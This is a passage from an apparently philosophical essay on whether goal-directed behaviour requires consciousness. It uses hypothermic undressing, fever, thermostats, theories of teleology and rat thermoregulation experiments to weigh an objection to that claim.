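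Rothschild and Schneider (1995), in *Terminal burrowing behaviour*, reviewed 69 deaths from cold that their institute in Berlin had examined between 1978 and 1994. Seventeen of the victims were partly or completely undressed. Fourteen of these lay in places that suggested they had tried to hide, such as under a bed, behind a wardrobe or, in one case, on the bottom shelf of a steel rack behind a spare wheel. Their clothes lay scattered in front of the hiding place. Twelve of the 14 had grazes on knees, elbows or other prominent parts of the body, but the clothes they had taken off showed no matching damage. Rothschild and Schneider conclude that they undressed before they crawled.

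Both of their explanations for the undressing involve the blood vessels of the skin, which narrow in the early stages of hypothermia. In one, cold eventually paralyses the nerves in the vessel walls, so the vessels widen, warm blood reaches the skin and the victim feels hot. In the other, the brain centre controlling the vessels fails after keeping them narrow for a long time, and this creates a false sensation of warmth. Wedin and colleagues also suspect a change in the narrowing of the vessels. If the vessels do widen, the victim loses heat faster even before undressing.

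Rothschild and Schneider attribute the burrowing to a primitive programme in the brainstem and compare it to the way hibernating animals retreat into a burrow. They think its goal is safety rather than warmth, because the victims lay down on cold steel or stone when they could have put their clothes back on. This is a guess based on the positions of the bodies, and someone too confused to dress might also crawl under a bed for no reason an observer could identify.

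All of this evidence was collected after death, so nobody could ask the victims whether they felt hot. Rothschild and Schneider themselves note that a core temperature of 28 to 32 °C can cause hallucinations and clouded consciousness, which might lead someone to undress without feeling warm. Some victims may have undressed before they were cold. *Accidental fatal hypothermia in elderly people with Alzheimer's disease* (2003) attributes the undressing of two victims, a woman of 89 and a man of 76, to dementia.

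It is also unclear how common the behaviour is. Rothschild and Schneider report 25 per cent but cite earlier figures of 17 and 75 per cent. In *Microscopic examination of pituitary glands in cases of fatal accidental hypothermia*, 5 of 34 victims had undressed and one had hidden. Undressed victims are probably over-represented in series of this kind, because an undressed body looks like the result of a crime and prosecutors ask for an autopsy.

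Alcohol is an obvious possible cause of the undressing, but in the Berlin series neither alcohol nor other substances had a significant effect on undressing or burrowing. In that series, 59 per cent of all the victims had at least 0.1 per cent alcohol in their blood. Wedin and colleagues found alcohol or other drugs in 67 per cent of the men and 78 per cent of the women, but all of their cases had undressed, so there was no comparison group.

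### Which goal to ascribe

Whether fever or undressing counts as self-undermining depends on the goal that an observer ascribes:

| Goal | Fever | Undressing in severe cold |
|---|---|---|
| A core temperature of 37 °C | Works against it | Works against it |
| Feeling comfortable | Works against it | Serves it, if the victim feels hot |
| Survival | Serves it in some infected animals; uncertain in hospital patients | Works against it |

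An observer with this much freedom in choosing the goal could make almost any behaviour look coherent by picking whatever goal it happened to achieve. To prevent this, the observer should choose the goal before looking at the outcome, and should be able to use it to predict how the system responds to a disturbance.

The raised temperature of a fever meets this condition. A feverish patient in a cool bath shivers, and an infected iguana in a cool spot moves somewhere warmer. Someone with heat stroke does not defend the higher temperature in this way. While a fever lasts, the body is not defending 37 °C, so it is misleading to describe the shivering as working against that goal.

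Survival fits less well as the goal, because no part of the system measures the patient's chances. Kluger emphasises that fever could have evolved if it helped only on average, and that it might place an unmanageable strain on someone with a heart condition. The fever does not stop because of that danger. Survival explains why animals have fevers roughly as saving lives explains why cars have seat belts, even though a seat belt holds just as tightly when the car is on fire.

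People can have conflicting aims too, but an observer has more evidence about which one matters more to them. Suppose a student wants to sleep well and to pass tomorrow's exam. If she stays up to revise because the exam matters more, she gives up sleep for a better mark and does not undermine herself. If she takes a sleeping pill with the coffee that was meant to keep her awake, she may get neither. An observer can ask her which aim comes first, or postpone the exam and see whether she goes to bed. A fever resembles staying up to revise, because it uses energy and causes discomfort but may bring a benefit. Sweating and shivering at once would resemble taking the pill with the coffee. But biologists can't find out what a fever is for by asking, so they have to work it out from evolution and from who survives.

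Breakdowns raise a separate problem. A runner who faints halfway through a marathon has not acted against her aim of finishing, because fainting is not something she did. But if heat stroke, the undressing and every other failure are treated the same way, temperature control can never fail the test, and the objector wins by definition, just as a defender does by defining voluntary acts as conscious ones.

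A fairer rule is to ask whether a mechanism responded to its input as it normally does. Under this rule, paralysed blood vessels are a breakdown, but the undressing was not if the victims did feel hot, because people who feel hot normally take off clothes. In that case the undressing was self-undermining, because it worked against both warmth and survival, and a few minutes of comfort hardly compensate for that.

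This does not settle much about consciousness. Undressing usually takes a waking person, so the case suggests that being awake does not protect against a false sensation. A defender of the target claim can reply that the victims behaved so poorly because their minds were clouded. Since severe cold also affects the rest of the nervous system, we cannot tell from these cases which loss was responsible. The deaths also provide no example of the involuntary responses working against one another while the system is intact, and in fever the suppression of sweating helps prevent such conflict.

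### Fever and the five questions

A fever restores its target after a disturbance, although the target is higher than usual and lasts only as long as the fever does.

A body with a fever can also warm itself in more than one way. A patient can shiver, reduce blood flow to her skin or pull up a blanket, while an iguana has to rely mainly on moving somewhere warmer. The involuntary responses come from a fixed set, as they do in normal temperature control.

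The parts of a fever do not work against the raised temperature target. They can work against the patient's survival, depending on the infection and the patient, but the trials have not established how often this happens.

A person with a fever cannot stop it just because she no longer wants it. She can choose not to use a blanket, but having to give a lecture in an hour will not stop her shivering. Paracetamol may stop it, because it reduces the production of prostaglandin E2. It would do the same if she took it by mistake, so the fever is responding to the drug, not to what she wants.

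She is aware of shivering and feeling cold, even when her core is warmer than normal. She is not aware that her target temperature has risen, and she may be wrong about the cause of her fever. Wrotek and colleagues note that some patients believe the infection heats the body directly, when the heat comes from the body's own response.

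## The thermostat and whether feedback control is enough for having a goal

A simple room thermostat contains a strip made of two metals bonded together. The metals expand by different amounts as they warm, so the strip bends. At a set temperature, say 20 °C, the strip has bent far enough to break an electrical contact and switch off the boiler. When the room cools, the strip straightens and the boiler comes back on. Turning the dial moves the contact, which changes the temperature at which the boiler switches off.

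If feedback control is enough for having a goal, a thermostat is a coherent system without consciousness, since it keeps a room near 20 °C and does nothing to defeat that end. The objector would then hardly need the example of the sleeper. Bach could accept this, since he already allows that a Roomba behaves coherently. A defender of the strict claim would more likely conclude that feedback is too low a standard. Philosophers disagree about what else having a goal requires, and the sleeper's body meets some of their conditions but not others.

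### Purpose defined by feedback

The idea that feedback explains purpose came out of a wartime engineering project. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering describes how Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was unsuccessful, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the current state and a target.

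Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback. They reasoned that to reach a goal, a thing must at some point receive signals from the goal that direct its behaviour. A homing missile receives such signals when it turns to follow a turning target. A machine aimed at a lamp may hit it without receiving any such signal on the way, and they classed this as behaviour without feedback.

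They also proposed that "teleological", a word philosophers apply to explanations in terms of ends, should mean only "controlled by negative feedback". This avoids an old puzzle. If the boiler is running because the room will be warm, a future event seems to cause a present one. With feedback, only the current air temperature acts on the strip. Bechtel and Bich (2024) point out in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* that on this definition the purpose is the machine's own and does not depend on what its builder wanted.

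The philosopher Richard Taylor, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), called the proposal original and provocative but did not accept it. Tugby, in *Teleology*, reports two of the problems that Taylor raised that year. One is that a pendulum disturbed by a gust of wind swings back to its lowest point in smaller and smaller arcs, yet few people would say that it aims to get there.

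The other problem concerns goals that nobody reaches, or that do not exist. Suppose a woman searches her house for keys that she left on a bus. Her search has a purpose, but the keys cannot send signals that guide it. Each empty drawer could count as feedback to keep looking, but only because she already has the keys in mind.

Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, defended the proposal with the example of a car that chases a man down a road to run him over. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if sensors and mechanical controls, rather than a human, steered it. The difference may not matter to someone predicting the car's next turn, but it would matter to a judge. As Tugby reads them, they were also willing to count a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as goal-directed. This is consistent,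 but if a compass has a goal, learning that the sleeper's temperature control has one tells us very little.

### Persistence, plasticity and the marble

The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to describe more exactly how goal-directed systems behave, using two criteria. A system has plasticity if it can reach the same end state by different routes or from different starting points. It has persistence if it makes up for disturbances along the way. An observer can test for both without opening up the system. A room with a thermostat warms to 20 °C whether it starts at 12 or 17 °C, and if somebody opens a window halfway through, the boiler runs for longer.

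In his formal version, Nagel describes a system by the states of its parts, here the air temperature and the boiler's output. He considers changes that would take the system out of its goal state if nothing else changed. The system is "directively organised" towards that state if, for some range of such changes, its other parts respond by restoring the state.

The width of this range makes goal-directedness a matter of degree. Suppose a room loses 100 watts for each degree it is warmer than the outside air. A 2-kilowatt boiler can then keep it at 20 °C until the outside temperature falls below 0 °C, and a 3-kilowatt boiler until it falls below −10 °C. By Nagel's measure, the bigger boiler makes the system more goal-directed, though most people would say only that it makes the system better at heating.

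A marble in a bowl also meets both criteria. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and rolls back if nudged. Nagel did not want to say that the marble has a goal, so he also required the variables to be independent of one another. For a marble a small distance x from the centre, the force pushing it back is −kx, where k depends on its weight and the curve of the bowl. The laws of motion therefore fix the force once the position is known. But if somebody cuts the wire between a house's thermostat and its boiler, the boiler can be on or off at any room temperature.

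The leaking bucket fails this requirement because the height of the water determines how fast it escapes. The sleeper's body meets it, because the nerve signals that narrow the blood vessels can be interrupted. Spinal anaesthesia blocks these signals to a patient's legs, so the vessels there can stay wide even when her core is cold.

Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls Nagel's independence requirement "somewhat obscure", and it does seem to depend on which connections we may remove. Nagel disconnects the thermostat before checking whether its variables are independent. If we could likewise remove the bowl, nothing would push a marble in the same position towards the centre, and its variables would look independent too. Some philosophers exclude the marble more simply by requiring a feedback loop with something like a sensor, but this brings them back to the 1943 definition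 and the problem of the lost keys.

Others count the marble as goal-directed to a very low degree. Tugby suggests this as an option and cites the biologist Daniel McShea, who locates the source of direction outside the thing that moves. A bacterium swimming towards food can recover from a wrong turn because the food's chemical traces surround it wherever it strays. McShea calls this kind of surrounding structure a field. For a thermostat, the field could be the air around the metal strip, and for a marble, the bowl.

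Behaviour also doesn't settle which goal a system has. On a −6 °C night, the room with the 2-kilowatt boiler settles at 14 °C while the boiler runs constantly. Judged by where the temperature settles, the goal is 14 °C, but we say it is 20 °C because we know the boiler would stop there. If somebody holds a lit match near the strip, the boiler stays off while the room gets colder. Everything the thermostat does is consistent with the goal of a warm strip, which a warm room usually accompanies.

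Okasha concludes from similar problems that we cannot determine a system's goal from its outward behaviour alone, and that if goals are real we should look for them inside the system. Tugby thinks the failures show that goals may not reduce to patterns of behaviour. In his view, being directed towards an end is one of the real powers things can have, so a missile can have a target it never hits.

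### What sweating is for

A function is what a part is for, while a goal is what a whole system pursues. A coat peg has a function but no goal. Okasha likewise points out that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what they are trying to achieve.

Tugby defends the view that a part performs a function when it contributes to a goal of the system it belongs to. On this view, the function of the sleeper's sweating is to remove heat by evaporation, and the goal it contributes to is a safe core temperature or, ultimately, her survival. The sweat glands have no goal of their own. They respond to signals from their nerves, whatever her core temperature is.

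On a very humid night, sweat may run off the skin without cooling it. Sweating still has its function on the philosopher Christopher Boorse's account, because sweat glands normally help to cool the body. Similarly, he says a diseased heart is for pumping blood even if it cannot pump any.

A behaviour's goal can also differ from its function. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which plankton move up and down over the course of a day. Wright says that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, which experimenters can check with lamps. He thought the function was to keep their oxygen supply constant, but Okasha considers it more likely that the movement helps them avoid predators. Similarly, the preoptic area responds to its own temperature and to signals from the skin, but the benefit comes from protecting the organs. An experimenter can separate the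 response from the benefit by cooling the area with a metal probe, just as a lamp can be used with plankton and a match with a thermostat.

This affects premise 3 of the objection, which claims that controlling body temperature is coherent behaviour. A textbook can show that sweating has a function without showing that anyone or anything is pursuing a goal. Since the reply defines coherence by goals, the objector also has to show that the sleeper has a goal.

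### Where goals might come from

Selected-effect accounts define a trait's function by the effects it had during natural selection, as Barandiaran and Rama explain in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (2025). On this view, the preoptic area is for regulating temperature because ancestors whose brains did this left more offspring. A thermostat has no such ancestors, so any purpose it has comes from the people who made and chose it. Oddly, this means that if a mutation gave a single mouse warmer fur, the extra warmth would help the mouse but would not yet be a function of the mutation. These accounts also concentrate on traits, so the objector can use them to explain what sweating is for but not whether the sleeper has a goal.

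Organisational accounts look at how an organism keeps itself going now. *Organisational teleology 2.0* (Bich 2024) develops a theory that Bich first worked out with Matteo Mossio. Living things contain structures, such as enzymes, that make processes possible without being used up by them, as a pipe directs water. Organisms are special because these structures depend on one another for their production and repair. The organism's activity therefore helps maintain the conditions for its own existence, and Bich takes this maintenance to be its basic goal.

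The sleeper fits this description. By keeping warm, she helps to preserve the brain and muscles that keep her warm. A thermostat, by contrast, stays in working order even if the house freezes. Bich borrows the distinction between serving a purpose and having one from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who criticised cybernetics in 1953. The thermostat serves the residents' purpose. The hypothalamus, considered apart from the body, would also only serve a purpose, because the goal belongs to the whole organism.

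Bich admits that the earlier theory may have included too much. When a thin layer of water is hotter below than above, it can form a regular pattern of rising and sinking currents, and on some interpretations this pattern helps to maintain itself. To exclude such cases, he now also requires regulation, meaning that some parts respond to conditions by changing what other parts do. A cell, for instance, makes ATP, the molecule that carries its energy, only when the supply is low. Temperature control is regulation of this kind, so on this account the sleeper actively pursues her goal. Bich also writes of cells making "decisions", but he means changes that depend on conditions, which would not persuade someone who thinks decisions have to be conscious.

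Tying goals to self-maintenance makes it hard to account for behaviour that doesn't help an animal survive. A salmon that swims upstream, spawns and dies seems to be pursuing something other than its own survival. A defender of the account could include reproduction, but then the goal is no longer simply what keeps this fish in existence.

Barandiaran and Rama share the organisational approach but set stricter conditions on behaviour. They point out that if every state a system tends towards were a goal, the main goal of every animal would be to die. For them, an action must be directed at a goal from the start and remain adjustable along the way. The agent must also respond to the result. If it succeeds, it moves on to something else, and if it fails, it tries again, changes its method or switches to another goal that makes sense for it. Repeating the same movement regardless of the result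 does not count. A thermostat with a broken boiler does this, since its contact stays closed as long as the room is cold.

Barandiaran and Rama's main example is a mistake that infants of 8 to 12 months make. An adult hides a toy in place A at least three times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant searches in A. Barandiaran and Rama still regard the search as goal-directed, partly because infants change direction if somebody moves the box they are heading for. They attribute the error to a conflict between a habit of going to A and a memory of seeing the toy at B. If they are right, behaviour can have a goal and still be incoherent, so premise 3 requires showing that the sleeper's behaviour is coherent as well as that it has a goal.

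Their conditions apply to behaviour that links sensing and movement, so a rat leaving a hot floor plate fits them better than the sleeper's sweating does.

### Goals in the eye of the observer

According to Okasha, the philosopher Daniel Dennett asks only whether it is useful to treat behaviour as if it came from beliefs and desires, which he calls taking the "intentional stance". Dennett thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the behaviour really comes from them. We could say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 °C and believes that it is 18 °C, and correctly predict that the boiler will come on. But we could make the same prediction in about as many words by describing the strip and the contact. The stance is more useful for a rat in a maze, because nobody could predict its next turn from a list of its neurons.

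Okasha doubts that "goal-directed" picks out a single kind of process. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" in 1958 so that biologists could discuss the goal-directedness of organisms without suggesting that evolution follows a plan. Ernst Mayr later applied it to processes, including temperature regulation, that an evolved programme guides to an endpoint. Okasha objects that genes respond too much to their surroundings to work as such a programme. He adds that knowing how a salamander regrows a leg tells us nothing about how a salmon finds its home stream. People may group these two processes together only because both remind them of someone consciously pursuing an aim.

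Okasha thinks that if goal-directed processes have something in common, the most promising candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. The representation does not have to be conscious. Awkwardly, the thermostat may do better on this test than the sleeper. The position of its contact corresponds to 20 °C and determines when the boiler stops, whereas the body has no explicit central reference signal for temperature, according to a glossary by an international commission of thermal physiologists that Bechtel and Bich cite. One could reply that a contact does not represent anything. In that case the thermostat has no goal in Okasha's sense, and perhaps the sleeper's temperature control has none either.

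Other philosophers reserve the word "purpose" for minds. Andrew Woodfield argued that our core idea of a goal involves wanting something, and that we extend it to processes whose inner causes resemble wanting. Nagel replied that a tadpole turns into a frog without any inner state that usefully resembles a desire. Learning researchers also refer to wants when they define goal-directed action, but they can test for such action without asking about consciousness.

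In her essay *The Objectivist Ethics*, the novelist Ayn Rand calls an organism's automatic functions "goal-directed" because they result in preserving its life, but she reserves "purposive" for the actions of a consciousness. On her account, the sleeper's shivering is goal-directed but not purposive. A thermostat is neither, because Rand thought only living things can have goals.

### What Bernard and Cannon meant

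The comparison with a thermostat may be misleading. Bechtel and Bich argue that the textbook idea of homeostasis, in which negative feedback holds each variable at a set point, comes from the cyberneticists and is much narrower than what Cannon and the nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard had in mind.

Bernard wrote in the 1870s that a constant internal environment, mainly the blood and the fluid around the tissues, makes a "free and independent life" possible. He described water as having only "relative constancy" and oxygen as "more or less constant", though readers have often taken him to mean that the body fixes each variable at one value. He cared that the tissues could keep working while conditions outside the body changed.

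When Cannon coined "homeostasis" in 1926, he chose "homeo-", from the Greek for "similar", instead of "homo-", meaning "same", because he expected some variation. He later illustrated the idea with blood sugar, which commonly varies between 70 and 130 milligrams per decilitre. When the level is high, some sugar flows into loose tissue under the skin and around the muscles, then flows back when the level drops. The liver and muscles also store sugar in another form. Serious symptoms appear only when the level falls to around 45, and above 180 the kidneys excrete sugar.

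Bechtel and Bich stress that these processes need not compare the sugar level with a set point. The flow into loose tissue is more like the leaking bucket than the thermostat, so it would probably fail Nagel's independence requirement. If so, an organism can pursue a goal partly through processes that are not themselves goal-directed.

Later physiologists invented new terms for changes that a fixed set point could not explain, such as fever, daily rhythms and hibernation. Bechtel and Bich think these changes fit an extended version of Bernard's and Cannon's view, in which the organism maintains whatever conditions keep it alive. A hibernating mammal still regulates its temperature, but at a lower level, and it warms up from time to time, which helps it get rid of waste products. Bernard saw hibernation as a loss of control, so Bechtel and Bich are correcting him on this point.

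A goal as broad as "conditions for carrying on living" brings back the risk of fitting the goal to the outcome. Bechtel and Bich do set a limit for fever, saying that a rise of 1 to 2 °C during an infection serves the organism but a rise of 4 to 5 °C does not. That limit comes from what the heat does to the animal and cannot be inferred from the temperature the body defends, since a body could defend a harmful temperature.

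### Which side the theories support

Applied to the three candidates for having a goal, the theories give different answers:

| Theory | Thermostat | Hypothalamus | Sleeping animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback definition | Purposeful | Purposeful as part of a feedback loop | Purposeful where feedback controls it |
| Nagel's criteria | Goal-directed | Has a function in a goal-directed system | Goal-directed |
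| McShea's fields | Directed by the air around it | Directed by the body around it | Directed by its surroundings |
| Selected effects | Purpose comes from people | Has a function | Its traits have functions |
| Organisational | Serves a goal | Serves a goal | Has and pursues a goal |
| Barandiaran and Rama's conditions | Goal comes from people | Part of an agent | Has goals, but sweating is not an action |
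| Intentional stance | Goal talk adds little | Goal talk may help | Goal talk often helps |
| Inner representation | Perhaps has a goal | Only if it represents a target | Only if it represents a target |
| Rand | No goal | Automatic function | Goal-directed but not purposive |

The organisational theory is the objector's strongest support. On this theory, the sleeper has a goal, with no awareness required, and the thermostat has none, so a defender cannot complain that the standard is too low. The objector must, however, attribute the goal to the sleeper as a whole, because on this theory her hypothalamus has no goal of its own. Nagel's criteria and the feedback definition also support the objection, but they are open to the complaint that their standard is too low, because they count the thermostat as having a goal too.

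Barandiaran and Rama's conditions for action give the reply some support because they exclude sweating. The representation theory also supports it if the brain stores no target temperature. But neither theory requires consciousness for having a goal, so a defender could use them to dismiss the sleeper as a counterexample, but there could still be another one. Rand's definition of "purposive" fits the reply more closely, but if coherent behaviour has to be purposive in her sense, the target claim is true by definition.

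Part of the disagreement is only about words. The sleeper's temperature control is "purposeful" under the 1943 definition, "goal-directed" for Nagel, and "goal-directed" but not "purposive" for Rand. Proponents of all three views could agree that it corrects disturbances, helps to keep her alive and runs without her awareness. Whether her brain represents a target temperature, however, is an empirical question that physiologists can investigate. None of these theories implies that her sweating is voluntary in the sense of depending on what she wants, so a defender can accept that she has a goal and still give the reply.

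### The thermostat and the five questions

A thermostat brings a room back to its target temperature after a disturbance, as far as the boiler allows. If somebody lets in cold air, the room cools for a while and then warms up again.

A thermostat cannot switch to another means of heating when one is blocked. An installer could add an electric heater that comes on if the boiler fails, and the system would then have a fixed set of responses, similar to a sleeping person's but smaller.

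A heating system with one boiler and one thermostat has little in it that could work against the goal of a warm room. It can still fail if it is badly installed, since a thermostat directly above a radiator switches the boiler off while the rest of the room is cold. An office with separate heating and cooling controls can run both at once if somebody sets the heating to 22 °C and the cooling to 20 °C, which wastes energy in the same way as sweating and shivering together.

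A thermostat keeps the heating on even when nobody wants the heat any more. If a family goes on holiday and forgets to turn it down, the boiler heats an empty house for two weeks. A motion sensor could prevent this, but it would be one more built-in connection, like the one that reduces sweating during dehydration. Although the family can set the dial according to what they want, the thermostat has no wants of its own that an observer could discover by changing how valuable the heat is.

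Hardly anyone thinks that a thermostat is aware of the room, the target or its own switching.

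## Rats that press a lever for heat

A thermostat does only what its builder wired it to do, and the sleeper's sweating and shivering are fixed, inborn responses. Animals also keep warm by learned actions, which are harder to dismiss as involuntary. The best-known example is a rat in a cold chamber that presses a lever to switch on a heat lamp. If the rat presses the lever because it wants the heat, its behaviour is voluntary, as the reply requires. But the rat is awake, so the objector can no longer assume that it is unaware of what it is doing.

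### Working for a heat lamp

Weiss and Laties (1961) taught rats to press a lever for short bursts of infrared heat and recorded the temperature under their skin. One of five rats began pressing almost as soon as it was in the cold, but most hunched down and shivered for several hours first. Weiss and Laties suggested that shivering is the rat's inborn response to cold, and that pressing takes over only when shivering fails to stop the skin from cooling further.

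The rats pressed less often when the lamp was stronger. Suppose a rat needs 60 units of heat a minute on top of what its body produces. It has to press 12 times a minute if each press gives 5 units, but only 6 times if each press gives 10. In a colder chamber it would need more heat and so more presses. An animal that simply worked harder for bigger rewards would have pressed more often for the stronger lamp.

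Pressing a lever for heat is goal-directed behaviour in the control sense. *Behavioral Thermoregulation in the Cold* includes a control diagram in which a discrepancy, or error signal, leads to the learned response. A similar diagram would describe a thermostat. The diagram does not show whether the rat presses because it expects heat or because cold skin triggers the movement, as pepper triggers a sneeze.

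### Keeping warm after brain damage

Satinoff's argument for several controllers relied on rats that still used behaviour to regulate their temperature after damage to the front of the hypothalamus. She and Rutstein published this result in 1970, according to *Thermoregulatory heat-escape/cold-seeking behavior in mice and the influence of TRPV1 channels*. Yahiro and colleagues describe a similar result from 1981, in which rats with preoptic damage became severely hypothermic in the cold but maintained their core temperature if they could work for heat.

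Almeida, Steiner and colleagues (2006), in *Neural Substrate of Cold-Seeking Behavior in Endotoxin Shock*, studied a simpler behaviour, walking to a warmer or cooler place. They used an electric current to destroy the preoptic area on both sides of the brain. In comparison rats, they lowered an electrode to 2 mm above the same target and left the current off. They then let the rats move along a 2-metre channel that was 15 °C at one end and 30 °C at the other. Healthy rats prefer about 24 °C in this apparatus.

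When the experimenters confined the rats to a short stretch of the channel at 17 or 28 °C, those with preoptic damage could not keep their body temperature stable. At 28 °C they overheated so badly that the experimenters cut the planned two hours to one to prevent heat stroke. With the whole channel open, rats with this damage still sought warmth after being cold and coolness after being hot. Almeida and colleagues explain that an animal usually moves because its skin has warmed or cooled, before its core temperature changes, so the temperature sensors in the preoptic area matter less for moving than for the involuntary responses.

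The experimenters also injected some rats with endotoxin, a bacterial substance that causes inflammation. A small dose made them seek warmth and develop a fever. After a dose 500 times larger, the rats went into shock, moved towards the cold end and cooled down. Almeida and colleagues regard both behaviours as useful, the second because cooling saves energy during severe inflammation.

Damage to two other parts of the hypothalamus, the dorsomedial and paraventricular nuclei, prevented or greatly reduced cold-seeking after the large dose. Rats with this damage still moved away from heat, so they could evidently sense warmth and walk to a cooler place. Almeida and colleagues therefore think the damage removed a motivation specific to severe inflammation.

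| Site of electrical damage | Involuntary defence against cold | Involuntary defence against heat | Moving away from heat or cold | Seeking cold in severe inflammation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preoptic area | Impaired | Impaired | Normal | Normal |
| Paraventricular nucleus | Normal | Normal | Normal | Greatly reduced |
| Dorsomedial nucleus | Impaired | Normal | Normal | Blocked |

Injecting the paraventricular nucleus with a chemical that kills nerve cells but spares the fibres passing between them had no effect on cold-seeking, so the signal for cold-seeking probably travels along fibres that pass through the nucleus to somewhere else. Almeida and colleagues describe the normal responses to heat and cold without showing the data, so it is hard to judge whether the damage had a small effect on those responses.

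Damage to the dorsomedial hypothalamus makes rats in a cold room colder but keeps rats in shock warmer. In *Cold-Induced Thermogenesis and Inflammation-Associated Cold-Seeking Behavior Are Represented by Different Dorsomedial Hypothalamic Sites*, the same laboratory made much smaller lesions and found that damage to different sites causes these effects. Heat production in the cold depends mainly on the upper part of this region, while cold-seeking depends on a site at the lower edge of the dorsomedial nucleus.

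Satinoff and Shan reported in 1971 that damage to the lateral hypothalamus, on either side of these areas, impaired pressing for heat. Such damage can leave the autonomic responses intact. But rats with this damage also tend to stop eating and drinking, and they move less. They might therefore press less for any reward, so the result is weaker evidence for a separate controller of temperature behaviour.

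### How separate the controllers are

Satinoff writes in *A Reevaluation of the Concept of the Homeostatic Organization of Temperature Regulation* that much of the older research was based on the assumption that if an animal's behaviour is organised around a goal, some part of its brain must organise it. Researchers looked for this integrator in the hypothalamus. The lesion experiments show that the preoptic area cannot be the only integrator.

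Silencing the lateral parabrachial nucleus, the brainstem relay for signals from the skin, disrupts both thermoregulatory behaviour and the involuntary responses, so these experiments do not show that the two have fully separate controllers. *Thermoregulatory behavior is disrupted in rats with lesions of the anteroventral third ventricular area* (2006) reports that behaviour also suffers after damage to tissue at the front of the hypothalamus, which the researchers had already linked to autonomic responses to heat.

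Satinoff found in 1964 that cooling the preoptic area of the brain made rats press a lever for heat. *The Role of BDNF and TrkB in the Central Control of Energy and Glucose Balance* describes experiments in which researchers used light to activate one type of warm-sensitive preoptic neuron in mice. The mice produced less heat and sought cooler places, and their body temperature fell quickly.

These stimulation results show what the preoptic area can influence when it is intact, so they are compatible with the lesion studies, which show what a rat can do without it. Learned behaviour and involuntary responses therefore seem to share information from the skin and to influence each other, although neither depends entirely on the other's controller.

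### Testing whether the rat wants the heat

*Physiological and Behavioral Mechanisms of Thermoregulation in Mammals* classes pressing a lever for a heat lamp as voluntary, motivated behaviour. A rat that stops pressing when it is warm seems to fit this description, since it no longer needs the heat, but habit alone could also explain why it stops. Past rewards could have linked cold skin to the movement of pressing, so that the rat stops when its skin warms up, whether or not it expects the lever to do anything.

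The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine use two tests to tell such a habit from goal-directed action as learning researchers define it. One of them, outcome devaluation, checks whether the action depends on how much the animal now wants the result. In a 1981 experiment by Christopher Adams and Dickinson, rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind without having to press. The experimenters then used a drug that causes nausea to make some rats dislike the pellets they had worked for and other rats dislike the free ones. Later, both groups could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything. The first group pressed less than the second.

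The test required a disconnected lever, because unpleasant pellets would have discouraged each press, and even a rat acting from habit would have pressed less after a while. Without pellets, the rats had to combine two facts they had learned separately: the lever produces these pellets, and these pellets are now unpleasant. The comparison group showed that nausea had not simply made all the rats less active.

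Adams reported in 1982 that the result depends on how much practice a rat has had. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after the devaluation, but rats that had made 500 did not. An observer who only watched the rats earn their pellets could not have told which ones were acting from habit.

Contingency degradation tests whether an animal has learned that its action causes the outcome. Suppose a rat has a 10 per cent chance of getting a pellet in any second when it presses a lever, and no chance when it doesn't. The experimenter then makes the chance 10 per cent in every second, whether or not the rat presses. Pellets still follow presses as often as before, but pressing no longer makes a pellet more likely. A rat that presses to get pellets should therefore stop.

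This test is hard to run with heat, because free heat also warms the rat and so reduces its need for more. With food, experimenters can avoid the problem by training two actions that earn different foods and then giving one of the foods for free. If the rat mainly gives up the action that earned that food, a general loss of appetite cannot explain the change.

In 1979, Hendersen and Graham came closest to a devaluation test with heat. They trained rats to avoid heat in warm surroundings and then tested them in the cold, where heat should be welcome. The rats gave up avoiding the heat sooner only if they had previously experienced it while they were cold. Balleine later found something similar with food. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food when hungry pressed less when full only if they had already eaten that food while full.

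Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning, meaning that an animal has to learn by experience what an outcome is worth to it in a particular bodily state. Shivering does not require such learning, since a cold rat shivers whether or not it has learned that shivering warms it.

A better test would train two groups of rats in the cold and let only one group feel the heat lamp when the rats were already warm. Both groups would then be tested while warm, with the lever disconnected from the lamp. If cold skin merely triggers a habit, both groups should press equally little. If the rats press because of what the heat is worth to them, those that have felt the lamp while warm should press less than the others.

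### Whether shivering or sweating could pass

Involuntary responses can also change through learning. In 1979, Lê, Poulos and Cappell repeatedly gave rats alcohol, which lowers body temperature, in the same surroundings. When the rats later received an injection without alcohol in those surroundings, their temperature rose. Their bodies had learned to counteract a drop in temperature before it happened.

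The rats had learned that the surroundings predict alcohol, but they need not have learned anything about the effects of producing more heat, so this learning does not make the response a goal-directed action. Outcome devaluation alone may not distinguish the two kinds of response. For example, a dog that has learned to salivate at a tone before meals might salivate less once the food has made it ill, even if it has never learned that salivating achieves anything.

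In the 1960s, Fred Sheffield found a way to separate the two kinds of learning. He gave dogs food after a tone only if they did not salivate. The dogs kept salivating, even though this lost them food. An equivalent test for sweating would cool an overheated person only when they stopped sweating. They would probably go on sweating, however much they wanted to be cooler.

In the late 1960s, Neal Miller and Leo DiCara reported that paralysed rats learned to raise or lower their heart rate, an autonomic response, for a reward. The paralysis was meant to stop them from changing it indirectly by moving. Cabanac and Serres used heat as the reward in a similar experiment in 1976. But Miller and Barry Dworkin later could not reproduce the 1960s results, so this line of research gives little reason to think that shivering or sweating could pass the tests for goal-directed action.

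People can make themselves sweat by running upstairs, but the voluntary act is the running. The sweating follows whether or not they want it.

### Pleasure as a possible guide

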